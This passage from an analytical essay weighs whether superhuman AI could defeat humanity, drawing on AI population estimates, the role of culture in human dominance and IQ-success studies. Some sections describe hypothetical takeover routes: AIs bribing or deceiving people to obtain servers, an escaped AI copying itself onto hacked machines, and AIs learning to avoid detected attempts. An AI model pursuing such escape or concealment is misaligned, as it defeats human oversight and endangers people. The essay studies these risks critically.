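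Karnofsky took both figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for such an AI arriving fairly early, around 2036. His figure for running the AI is a tenth of her central estimate. Using her central estimate and leaving the training figure alone reduces the number of copies to about 32 million, although Karnofsky points out that using her central estimates throughout would give a higher number than his. The number also depends on how long training took, which the calculation leaves out. Hardware that did all the training in three months could run well over a billion copies at once, while hardware that needed two years could run about 160 million.

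Actual training runs have been much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, put the largest one it knew of, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy, that is enough for only about 160,000 copies for a year. But Epoch AI also found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10<sup>30</sup> operations a little under five years after Grok 4.

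Estimating the number of workers from what AI systems produce gives a different answer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same day's work. Its token use on software tasks of known length suggests between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's hardware by the estimated computing power of a human brain, which is closer to Karnofsky's approach, gives only about 100,000.

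These estimates cover only the tasks that AI could already do, whereas Karnofsky assumes copies that can do any remote job. They are also out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year, so if the number of digital workers grew at the same rate, the median would now be above 20 million. An AI population in the hundreds of millions is plausible, but having enough hardware to run it does not show that each member could do what a capable person does.

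Karnofsky's title also contains a new ambiguity, because "AI" can mean one system or all of them together. AI systems might together do more work than humanity without any one of them being able to defeat anyone. Karnofsky deals with this by assuming that the AIs coordinate against people, and leaves why they would to later essays. On that assumption, he is right that spreading AI among many companies and governments wouldn't help much. But his argument depends heavily on the assumption. The citizens of almost any dictatorship vastly outnumber its soldiers, yet dictatorships can last for decades because the citizens don't all act at once.

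Karnofsky also considers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He replies that the AIs might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them, or convince a company that its machines were earning money for it. He compares them to rebels who avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can win. Unlike rebels, however, the AIs would have to plot on computers whose owners could inspect them or turn them off, at least until the AIs had secured hardware of their own. But if the owners were firms like the ones Patel describes, turning the computers off might put them out of business.

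Keeping the number of AIs small is not a complete answer either. Karnofsky points out that a single AI that escaped could rent or break into other computers and run copies of itself on them.

### Whether better equipment counts

Bostrom's book, which the reading group discusses in *Superintelligence 5*, counts great speed, or a large number of minds working together, as forms of superintelligence. Someone who uses the word "intelligent" differently could object that speed, memory and copying are only better equipment, and that an AI with these advantages is not more intelligent than we are, just as a clerk who is given a calculator finishes sooner but doesn't become cleverer.

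Whether we call these abilities "intelligence" makes little difference to the risk. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times. One thought may take a huge number of ticks, so computers don't necessarily think ten million times as fast. But an AI that worked just fifty times as fast as the people guarding a network could do nearly a year's worth of searching for weaknesses in a week. The guards would be in trouble even if they could have come up with all of its ideas themselves.

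An AI's speed helps less with tasks that depend on slow physical processes. An AI can't make concrete set faster or speed up a patient's recovery in a drug trial, so fast hardware might give it a huge advantage in hacking but a modest one in developing new weapons. This is another reason to assess the abilities separately.

The objection does affect what people can do about the danger. Factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and large data centres are hard to hide. If an AI's advantage came mainly from having a lot of hardware, governments could track that hardware and owners could withhold it. Neither measure would help much if the advantage came from better ideas that could run on a laptop.

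### How much ability the conclusion needs

An AI might take control if it was good enough at finding security holes, staying hidden and getting people to do things for it, even if it could not tell a joke or bring up a child. So the argument's conclusion doesn't require an ability to achieve almost any goal, though critics who make the charge of equivocation often say it does. An AI that was better than us at nearly everything might still fail because it couldn't stop someone from switching it off.

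How capable an agent must be depends on its opposition. Bostrom imagines an agent that is patient, never works against itself and has no opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to take over much of the accessible universe, and so would some sets of abilities that were strong in only a few narrow areas. Such modest abilities would be enough only because nobody is trying to stop the agent.

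One reader of the summary worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would rather close the stock markets, or make every buyer sign on paper in person, than let one trader dominate. To keep the markets open, the AI would also need political skill, and then perhaps the skill to hide how much it owned. Human resistance tends to increase the number of abilities an AI needs, but it still needs far fewer than it would to achieve "almost any goal".

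Carlsmith gives two more reasons to set the bar fairly high. An AI that outperforms the best individual at a task may not outperform the best organisation, especially one with trustworthy AI of its own. There is also a wide range of ability between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", so we shouldn't assume that a better-than-human AI can do everything physics allows. He has yet to hear of a level of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that there is one.

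The number of attempts matters too. If AIs made 200 independent attempts to seize power, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. But the attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from the failures. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He also warns that more capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so fewer failures might mean only that the AIs had become more careful.

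The restated argument avoids the original charge of equivocation, and anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step they doubt. Smaller ambiguities remain. "Persuasion", for example, might mean changing people's answers to a survey or getting a guard to open a door, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. This is the same gap between cleverness and getting one's way, but it is easier to notice in a single ability, and researchers can test for it.

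The drawback is that each ability needs its own evidence. A new proof in mathematics is evidence of ability in scientific research but very little evidence of ability in persuasion. A defender also can't argue that a superior mind would find some way to win that nobody has imagined. That may be true, but it relies on the general claim about superior minds that the list of abilities was meant to replace.

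The restatement also stops depending on the comparison with gorillas. Carlsmith calls the version about chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees have no more control over mice than elephants have over moths, and they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. These are good reasons not to rest much on the comparison, but almost anyone can follow it. Few readers know enough about banking, computer security and police work to judge whether an AI could rent servers through a shell company and keep them running while the police looked for it.

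## What gave humans their advantage over other animals

The human-dominance argument, unlike Carlsmith's, depends on the comparison with animals, because its first premise attributes human control over other species to human intelligence. In the everyday sense of "intelligence", this means that humans are in control because each person reasons, learns and solves problems better than an ape does. Some anthropologists think this leaves out most of how humans gained control. If they are right, the premise is false in its everyday sense, regardless of what machines turn out to be able to do.

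Other animals give little support to the premise that intelligence brings dominance. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but do not dominate them, and quite often die in encounters with them. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest species in an area controls the rest. We therefore have to work out the cause of human dominance without a second case to compare it with.

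### What Franklin's sailors did not know

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that humans are probably smarter than chimpanzees, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that no human is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one human habitat. People manage it through cumulative culture, which is the knowledge, tools and institutions that each generation inherits and adds to.

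One of their main examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. It had two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and when food ran short the men set off on foot. All 129 died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years.

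Catching a seal in the Arctic winter takes a long series of steps. The hunter finds a breathing hole under the snow, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and probes its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covers most of the hole and leaves a bit of down over the gap. Then he stands still in the dark, perhaps for hours, until the down moves, and strikes with a harpoon that has a detachable head tied to a line. He also needs a lamp that burns seal fat, because there are no trees, and waterproof boots, which someone has to sew with a needle that makes holes narrower than the thread. Franklin's men did not work all this out in about two years, even though they had the same kind of brain as the Inuit.

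Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the local Inuit, who taught him to dress in skins, catch seals and drive dogs. His crew survived both winters and then became the first to travel the whole length of the Northwest Passage.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Boyd and colleagues allow that lead from tinned food may have made Franklin's men sicker, and sick men are a poor test of what healthy ones could invent. They also call the island rich in animals but describe the wider region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and the people who lived there lived in small groups. More than a hundred men arriving together might have gone hungry even with good harpoons, whereas Amundsen had only six companions. Amundsen's success is also partly evidence for the importance of intelligence, because he needed some to notice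 that his neighbours knew something useful and to learn it in two winters.

A second case avoids most of these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, its bows, its fishing spears and the long entrance tunnels that kept snow houses warm. People remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but did not know how to make them. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The group adopted them at once, and its population, which had been falling, began to grow.

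These people knew the Arctic, knew that a kayak was possible and badly needed one, yet they went without one for nearly two generations. This does not show that nobody could ever reinvent the kayak, because a small, bereaved group has little time for experiments.

### Copying without understanding

Boyd and colleagues use a model from evolutionary theory to answer the objection that human intelligence deserves the credit because culture only spreads what clever individuals have discovered. Suppose that the right way to hunt in present conditions brings in 10 units of food, and that working it out alone takes effort equal to 4 units. Everyone who works it out gains 6. The first person to copy them avoids that effort and gains 10, so copying spreads. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, and conditions may have changed since anyone last worked out the right method. Copying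 stops spreading when copied methods work only 60 percent of the time, because copiers then also gain 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Everyone is then exactly as well off as when nobody copied.

Culture therefore helps a population only if it also improves what there is to copy. Boyd and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy, and copy when it is hard. They can start from a good bow and adjust it, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. They can also copy whoever does best. A hunter who combines one neighbour's bow with another's way of plaiting the sinew may end up with a better bow than either neighbour has, without anyone having had a new idea.

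This last method requires very little understanding, and too much confidence in one's own reasoning can interfere with it. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box, including some steps that visibly do nothing. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and so get the reward more efficiently, which makes them look cleverer by everyday standards.

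The children's habit is useful when nobody can see what a step is for. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years. A bright cook who shortened the process because the food tasted just as good might slowly poison the family.

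### Pinker's cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger role. Nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Over many generations, prey evolve speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways around them. Humans can reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or remove a poison within a lifetime, while the prey can respond only by evolving. Pinker thinks this gave humans a tremendous advantage, and mentions the large animals that prehistoric humans are thought to have wiped out whenever they entered a new region.

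He illustrates the reasoning with an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, and light a fire there with old termite nest, which gives off thick smoke. Smoke rising elsewhere shows them the other exits, which they block. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, a man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo. The hunters had probably inherited the knowledge that termite nest makes good fuel for this, but the man with the vine seems to have been improvising.

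Pinker credits language and cooperation as well as reasoning. The three evolved together, and each made the others more valuable. People lose little by trading knowledge, because someone who teaches a friend to fish can still fish. Hands and upright walking came before large brains, and may have made it worthwhile to think of ways to change the environment. Pinker also accepts that the Inuit owe their life in the far north much more to parkas, kayaks and harpoons than to changes in their bodies.

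He and Boyd and colleagues therefore agree on many of the causes. They disagree mainly about how well people understand the tools they use and improve. People probably understand some techniques better than others, since a hunter can see why blocking an exit works but a cook can't see the cyanide in food.

Pinker is also a prominent sceptic about AI risk, which is consistent with his account. The account explains how a species that already needed food and mates came to get them by reasoning, but it does not imply that a machine that reasons well would have similar goals.

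### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans were more intelligent in general, young children should be ahead of apes by about the same amount on all kinds of problems. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 kinds of task, which took three to five hours spread over several days. Physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick. Social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was and copying a solution. The table shows the average share of correct answers overall and on three of the tasks.

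| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were much better at learning from others but no better overall at physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set adult humans apart.

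Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal *Science* as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, which makes the equal physical scores less surprising. Older children would presumably have done better than the apes on both halves of the test. The experiment shows how large the social gap already is when the physical gap is close to zero.

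Herrmann and colleagues raise two further doubts. The first is that humans designed and ran the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks, although earlier studies gave no evidence that apes did better when another ape took the human's place. The second is that the children also beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. The special human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts, which would be closer to Pinker's view.

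Either way, the difference is mental. Everyday intelligence includes learning, so a defender of the first premise can fairly count some of this evidence in its favour. But people take IQ tests alone, so the tests hardly measure learning by copying others, the ability in which toddlers are furthest ahead of apes.

Skill with people is not enough for dominance either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and dogs have not become a dominant species.

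### Why large brains took so long to bring power

In the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a reader quotes David Chapman's argument in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman says that technologies that made humans much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not depend on such an increase either. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people have farmed for only the last 12,000 years or so, about 4 percent of that time. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich similarly write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that lack cultural learning.

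Chapman overstates the case. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed, and no chimpanzee has done anything comparable. Still, most of our species' 300,000 years had passed by then.

Defenders of the first premise reply that the mind was changing too. Human brains are about three times the size of apes', and they grew quickly over the last 500,000 years. Pinker cites genes connected with speech and brain size that show signs of natural selection in the human line. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that teaching, accurate copying and innovation evolved as adaptations to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who moved between camps and cooperated with people outside their families. Boyd and colleagues add that culture may have favoured larger brains, because there was more worth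 learning. If so, we cannot neatly separate what brains and culture each contributed to the human advantage.

This reply helps explain why people differ from chimpanzees, but it is much less helpful in explaining why people today have so much more power than people 30,000 years ago, which is the part of Chapman's argument that is harder to answer.

However, we should expect a long delay if people use what they know to discover more. Suppose a population's stock of know-how grows by 0.01 percent a year. It takes about 7,000 years to double, so nobody would notice any progress in a lifetime, but after 100,000 years it is about 22,000 times as large. If the population instead forgets slightly faster than it learns, so that its stock shrinks by 0.01 percent a year, almost nothing is left after the same 100,000 years. Real growth has been far less steady, but the example shows how a tiny difference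 can determine whether a population ever becomes powerful.

That difference could be mental. In the models of *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, social learning takes hold among animals with an intermediate amount of knowledge, because those that know too little have nothing reliable to copy and those that know a great deal hardly need to copy. The paper compares this with findings that cumulative culture appears only once individuals are good enough at solving problems. But the difference could also come from group size or luck. The delay is therefore compatible with a mental cause, if we don't expect a better brain to make its first owners powerful.

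### What AI inherits

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that more or less the same genes let people chip handaxes and later invent farming, guns and nuclear reactors. A bee's brain lets it build hives but not dams, whereas humans did not have to evolve a special part of the brain to build reactors. They conclude that some general capacity made all these achievements possible.

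People's ability to do nuclear physics is good evidence that human intelligence is general, since evolution could not have prepared anyone for the subject. It is weaker evidence that intelligence alone is enough, because people with much the same brains spent tens of thousands of years without building a reactor, and those who eventually built one had inherited centuries of physics and a large industry. Pinker thinks people reach such subjects by reusing their ideas about space and force, as when we speak of a price going up, but he stresses that this is hard. He says that in most times and places people have had number words only for "one", "two" and "many".

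One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says language models take advantage of a "culture overhang", because they absorb from the internet what people took thousands of years to work out. The reader also doubts that anyone could have achieved much with such a model in 1950, even with today's computers, since there would have been no internet for it to learn from. This makes the culture-first account less reassuring than it first seems, because if inherited knowledge made humans powerful, a machine that can take in far more of it than any person deserves close attention.

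However, not all of culture is written down. Franklin's men died despite having a library. Boyd and colleagues report that children in many societies learn mostly by watching and practising, from older people who rarely explain anything. Someone who had read every description of how the Inuit prepare caribou skins would still ruin many skins. An AI that learns from text probably inherits most in subjects such as mathematics, where people write nearly everything down, and less in subjects that people learn by apprenticeship.

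*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues against seeing these models as intelligent agents. A library is also a cultural technology, and nobody expects one to take over, but a library doesn't add to its own collection, whereas the AI that settled one of Erdős's questions added to what people knew. The model of copying suggests that AI systems would gradually go out of date if they only repeated what people, and then other AIs, had written. To build up an advantage of their own, they would also have to make discoveries and pass them on.

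AIs might pass on their skills very quickly. Another reader of the post points out that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, while an AI could copy itself in minutes. It would not lose skills the way a human group can forget how to build kayaks after an epidemic kills its elders.

### The tools that people already hold

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that two differences between people and chimpanzees, symbolic language and technology that builds on itself, were steps from zero to one. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and after that it can only improve what it has. Both steps also came mostly after our species appeared, through the exchange of ideas and tools rather than a sudden improvement in individual brains. Vinding therefore thinks the comparison with chimpanzees leads people to overestimate the chance that one AI will suddenly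 become far more capable than everyone else. He adds that this is no reason for complacency.

He is right that our position differs in an important way from that of gorillas, which had no locks, laws or written records when humans appeared and could not discuss what to do about them. An AI would enter a world in which people own the factories and can use economics and game theory to think about how it might behave. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that people have long used their best machines to design better ones. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chipmaker Intel, whose faster chips help it design the next generation. Intel's growth still slowed as it got bigger, and Vinding expects a shortage of hardware or energy to slow self-improving software similarly.

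But one side can lose control to another without a step from zero to one. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) is sceptical of the value of intelligence and points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as our species. Yet he grants that among humans, the side with the more sophisticated technology has tended to win over decades and centuries. Both sides had language and tools, and the losers often understood a good deal about what was happening to them. Cleverer brains didn't decide these contests, which fits Vinding's view of where power comes from, but the side with worse technology still tended to lose.

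Vinding's chess example has a similar weakness. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner starts at around 300 and the best human has reached 2,882. Estimates that Vinding cites put the best possible machine at about 3,600. Human players therefore cover more than 2,500 points, and the champion is only about 700 points from the top. This counts against the popular picture in which all humans are bunched together far below what is possible. But the expected score of a player who is *d* points behind is

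1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>),

which for *d* = 700 is about 0.017. The champion could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. A gap can be small compared with the range of human ability and still be large enough to decide nearly every game.

Chess players start with equal pieces, however, and Vinding's better point is that people would start with far more pieces than an AI. How long people keep that advantage depends partly on what they hand over to AI. The shipping company that let an AI take over its decisions gave up its advantage gradually. Today's AI gets its training data, chips and electricity from people, whereas the first humans did not need gorillas to teach or equip them. This gives people a say in what AI becomes, but it also means that an AI need not invent the tools it might one day use against them.

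### How far the comparison supports the bridging premise

The animal comparison supports part of the bridging premise that a large enough advantage in everyday intelligence brings a decisive advantage in achieving goals. People have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and have not succeeded, so some mental difference was necessary for humans to gain their advantage. A mental difference can also lead to an enormous difference in power if it lets one group accumulate knowledge that the other cannot.

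The comparison does not show that the mental difference was sufficient. Franklin's sailors starved even though they were far more intelligent than any seal, and the Greenlanders without kayaks were as intelligent as those who had them. Our ancestors had to be able to learn from each other, but they also needed hands, cooperation, a large enough population and a great deal of time. An AI may need far less time, because it may get much of the accumulated knowledge in a few months of training, but it still has to get the equivalent of hands and cooperation.

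Defenders can make the first premise more plausible by counting culture as part of intelligence. Klotz notes that people usually credit human achievements to a "general intelligence" that already includes language and cumulative cultural learning. But like counting coordination, this broader definition makes the premise about AI harder to support, because an AI that solves hard problems alone has shown only part of intelligence in this sense.

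The closest parallel to the rise of humans would be a population of AIs that improved its know-how faster than people using AI could, and no longer needed people to keep going. Researchers can look for early signs of this by checking whether AI systems pass useful discoveries on to their successors, whether those successors build on them, and how much of the work stops when human staff are away.

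## What greater mental ability buys among people

People who grow up in the same country inherit much the same knowledge and tools, so comparing them shows more directly how much extra everyday intelligence helps. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have made such comparisons among very large numbers of people. If very clever people do only slightly better than everyone else, defenders of the bridging premise have to explain why a bigger advantage in intelligence would help so much more.

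### What test scores predict

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) includes a 2007 meta-analysis of studies that tested people's intelligence and later recorded how they had done in life. Because the test came first, a good job cannot have caused a good score. The most suitable studies tested people before age 19 and followed them up after age 29, covering about 26,000 to 43,000 people depending on the outcome. The table gives correlations, adjusted for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

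| Outcome | Intelligence | Parents' social status | School grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Occupation | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Income | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If intelligence and success both follow bell curves, these correlations imply that the more intelligent of two people picked at random will have more education about 69 percent of the time, a better occupation 65 percent of the time and a higher income 57 percent of the time. Each figure would be 50 percent if intelligence and success were unrelated.

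The correlation between intelligence and income depends a lot on age. Across all the studies, it was 0.01 for people in their early twenties, when many of the most intelligent are probably still studying, and 0.31 for people in their late thirties. Even at the higher figure, most differences in income have other causes.

Income is also a poor measure of the ability to achieve goals, since many people want other things more. Strenze collects meta-analyses of other kinds of success. Intelligence has a correlation of 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of someone's work, 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity in the group, 0.07 with success in negotiations and 0.05 with happiness. The negotiation figure comes from only five studies with 862 people, but negotiation is the closest of these to what the mayor does with ministries. Happiness might indicate whether people get what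 they want, but clever people may want things that are harder to get.

Strenze describes three explanations of why test scores predict success. Intelligence may help people solve problems in their lives. A comfortable home may improve both their scores and their prospects. Or the scores themselves may give people opportunities, as when American colleges select students with tests that closely resemble IQ tests. The second explanation can't fully account for the link, because intelligence still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. The third is hard to test, and Strenze found only one published study that had tried. The third explanation matters for AI because a machine that scored well on a college entrance test would not get a place at college as a result.

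### Swedish executives and politicians

Population averages are weak evidence about people with a lot of power. Sweden has unusually good evidence on powerful people, because for decades its army tested nearly every man at about 18. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man to judge traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

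Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the results for 1.3 million men with later records of who ran companies. About 26,000 had become chief executives. At companies with assets of more than about 1.3 billion dollars, the median chief executive had scored higher than 83 percent of men on the intelligence test and 92 percent in the interview. He was taller than 74 percent of men and earned more than 99.9 percent.

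Patel suspects that extreme power correlates less with intelligence than with height, but among Swedish executives intelligence mattered more than height. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributes to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. They gave a weight of 58 percent to psychologists' ratings of character from conscription interviews, 31 percent to intelligence and 12 percent to height. An extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Patel was thinking of presidents and dictators, however, and the evidence supports his broader view that other traits matter more than intelligence. The estimate may understate the role of intelligence a little, because the psychologists had seen the test results and may have rated more intelligent conscripts higher on character.

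Together, the three traits account for only about a tenth of how much more large-company executives earn than other people. More than 60,000 men in the sample had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. Many of them became engineers or doctors and may never have wanted to run a company. But even among men who went into management, more than 100 had such a combination for every man who ran a large company. Adams and colleagues conclude that these traits may be necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient, and suggest that experience, connections and luck explain some of the difference.

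Politicians are much like executives. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same army tests for men born between 1951 and 1980 who stood for office. Losing candidates scored slightly above the average man, elected council members scored higher, and mayors higher still. Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 110. Members of parliament scored about 0.84 above, or nearly 113, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

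A privileged upbringing does not explain the politicians' scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their brothers and found a gap in intelligence 70 percent as large as the one between politicians and the general population. The politicians' fathers also had incomes similar to those of other men.

These records include people like the logician and the mayor. Doctors and academic social scientists scored higher than mayors on the intelligence test, but academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest leadership scores among the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. The mayor with the middling school record would be slightly unusual in Sweden.

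### Whether the gain stops at the top

Extra intelligence might help people up to a point and then stop helping. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) seemed to find such a point in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, which compared the army test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average intelligence rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A news release from the University of Amsterdam (2023) attributes much of this to luck and to the social environment people are born into.

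The finding attracted attention partly because it suggested that the highest earners don't owe their pay to superior intelligence. But it is about how intelligent the highest earners are, while the bridging premise depends on how well the most intelligent people do.

The best-paid men can have a lower average IQ than the men paid slightly less, even if every extra point raises a professional's pay. Suppose half of the best-paid men are professional managers with an average IQ of 130, and the other half are heirs with an average IQ of 100 whose family firms pay them handsomely. Together they average 115. If the men in the next pay bracket down are all professionals with an average of 116, average IQ falls at the top. Adams and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction among Swedish executives. Those who had founded or inherited a family company scored about half a standard deviation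 lower than those who ran companies that no family controlled.

Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, studied men in Finland, which also tests its conscripts, and measured both average intelligence at each level of earnings and average earnings at each level of intelligence. The main comparison used earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, as the Swedish study had. Average intelligence rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale, with no plateau, and 29 percent of the men in the best-paid 1 percent had the highest of nine possible test scores. Average earnings also rose with intelligence at every level, most steeply near the top. Terviö cites another Finnish study, of patents, in which about 7 percent of the men with the highest score for visual reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

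Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later compared more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway. According to their abstract, reproduced in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the best-paid 1 percent in both countries scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, although some men with high scores earned very little.

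Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. Terviö considers whether rich Swedes take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records omit, or whether future top earners there took the test less seriously, but has no evidence for either. The gain from intelligence probably does continue into the top few percent of the population. But the mayors, members of parliament, heads of large companies and best-paid men of all three countries have average or median scores equivalent to an IQ of only about 110 to 115.

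### Why winners are seldom the cleverest people

Intelligence can greatly improve a person's chance of reaching high office even if hardly anyone in high office is brilliant. Suppose 1,000 people compete for office and 10 of them are brilliant. The brilliant people start with 3 points and the others with 1. Everyone rolls two six-sided dice, one for nerve and one for luck, adds both numbers to their points, and gets into office with a total of 13 or more. A brilliant person has a 1 in 6 chance of getting in, while anyone else has a 1 in 36 chance. On average, about 29 people get in, and fewer than 2 of them are brilliant.

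A brilliant person needs at least 10 from the two dice, which happens in 6 of the 36 possible rolls. Anyone else needs a double six, which happens in 1 of the 36. On average, the people who get into office will therefore include

10 × 6/36 ≈ 1.7 brilliant people and 990 × 1/36 = 27.5 others.

Brilliance makes a person six times as likely to succeed, but about 94 percent of those who succeed are not brilliant, because there are so many ordinary people that a few of them will have both nerve and luck.

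The heads of large Swedish companies fit this pattern. Fewer than a fifth of them were in the top 5 percent for intelligence. If the share had been exactly a fifth, a man in the top 5 percent would have been nearly five times as likely as other men to run a large company, but four out of five company heads would still have come from the other 95 percent.

The example depends on brilliant people being rare, but brilliant machines might not be. If 500 of the 1,000 competitors were copies of a brilliant machine, about 83 of them would get into office, along with about 14 of the 500 ordinary people. That assumes each copy succeeds or fails independently, whereas real copies would share weaknesses and might all fail together. It also assumes that the rules allow machines to compete. Boards appointed the Swedish executives and political parties chose the mayors, so these studies are about people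 who gained power with others' consent.

### Individuals and nations

Patel's case that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals relies on the economist Garett Jones and his 2015 book *Hive Mind*. Jones and Joel Schneider had found that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual. They calculated that if intelligence had no other effect, differences in average IQ would account for about a sixth of the income inequality between countries. Average scores are much more closely related to national income than that, and Jones attributes much of the rest to people's effects on each other.

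One such effect comes from work with many steps, where small differences between workers can become large differences between factories. If a product needs ten steps and each worker gets theirs right 95 percent of the time, the whole product will be right about 60 percent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). At 90 percent accuracy per worker, this falls to about 35 percent. Jones also reviewed experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Students at American colleges with higher average entrance scores cooperated more often.

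Critics object first to the data. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who compiled the best-known set of national averages, originally had test results for 81 countries and estimated the averages for another 104 from those of nearby countries. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa, they found a considerably higher average than Lynn and Vanhanen had reported and doubted that the tests measured the same ability there as in Europe. Jones can answer that scores on international school tests in mathematics and science also correlate with national income, but those scores depend even more directly on the quality of schools.

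A second problem is that a strong correlation between nations' average scores and average incomes doesn't by itself show that people make each other more productive. One person's income depends a lot on luck, but good and bad luck largely cancel out across millions of people. Scores and income would therefore correlate more closely across nations than across individuals even if nobody affected anyone else. Jones also needs the finding that each point goes with a larger difference in income between nations than between individuals. Whether high scores make countries rich or the other way round matters most for this finding.

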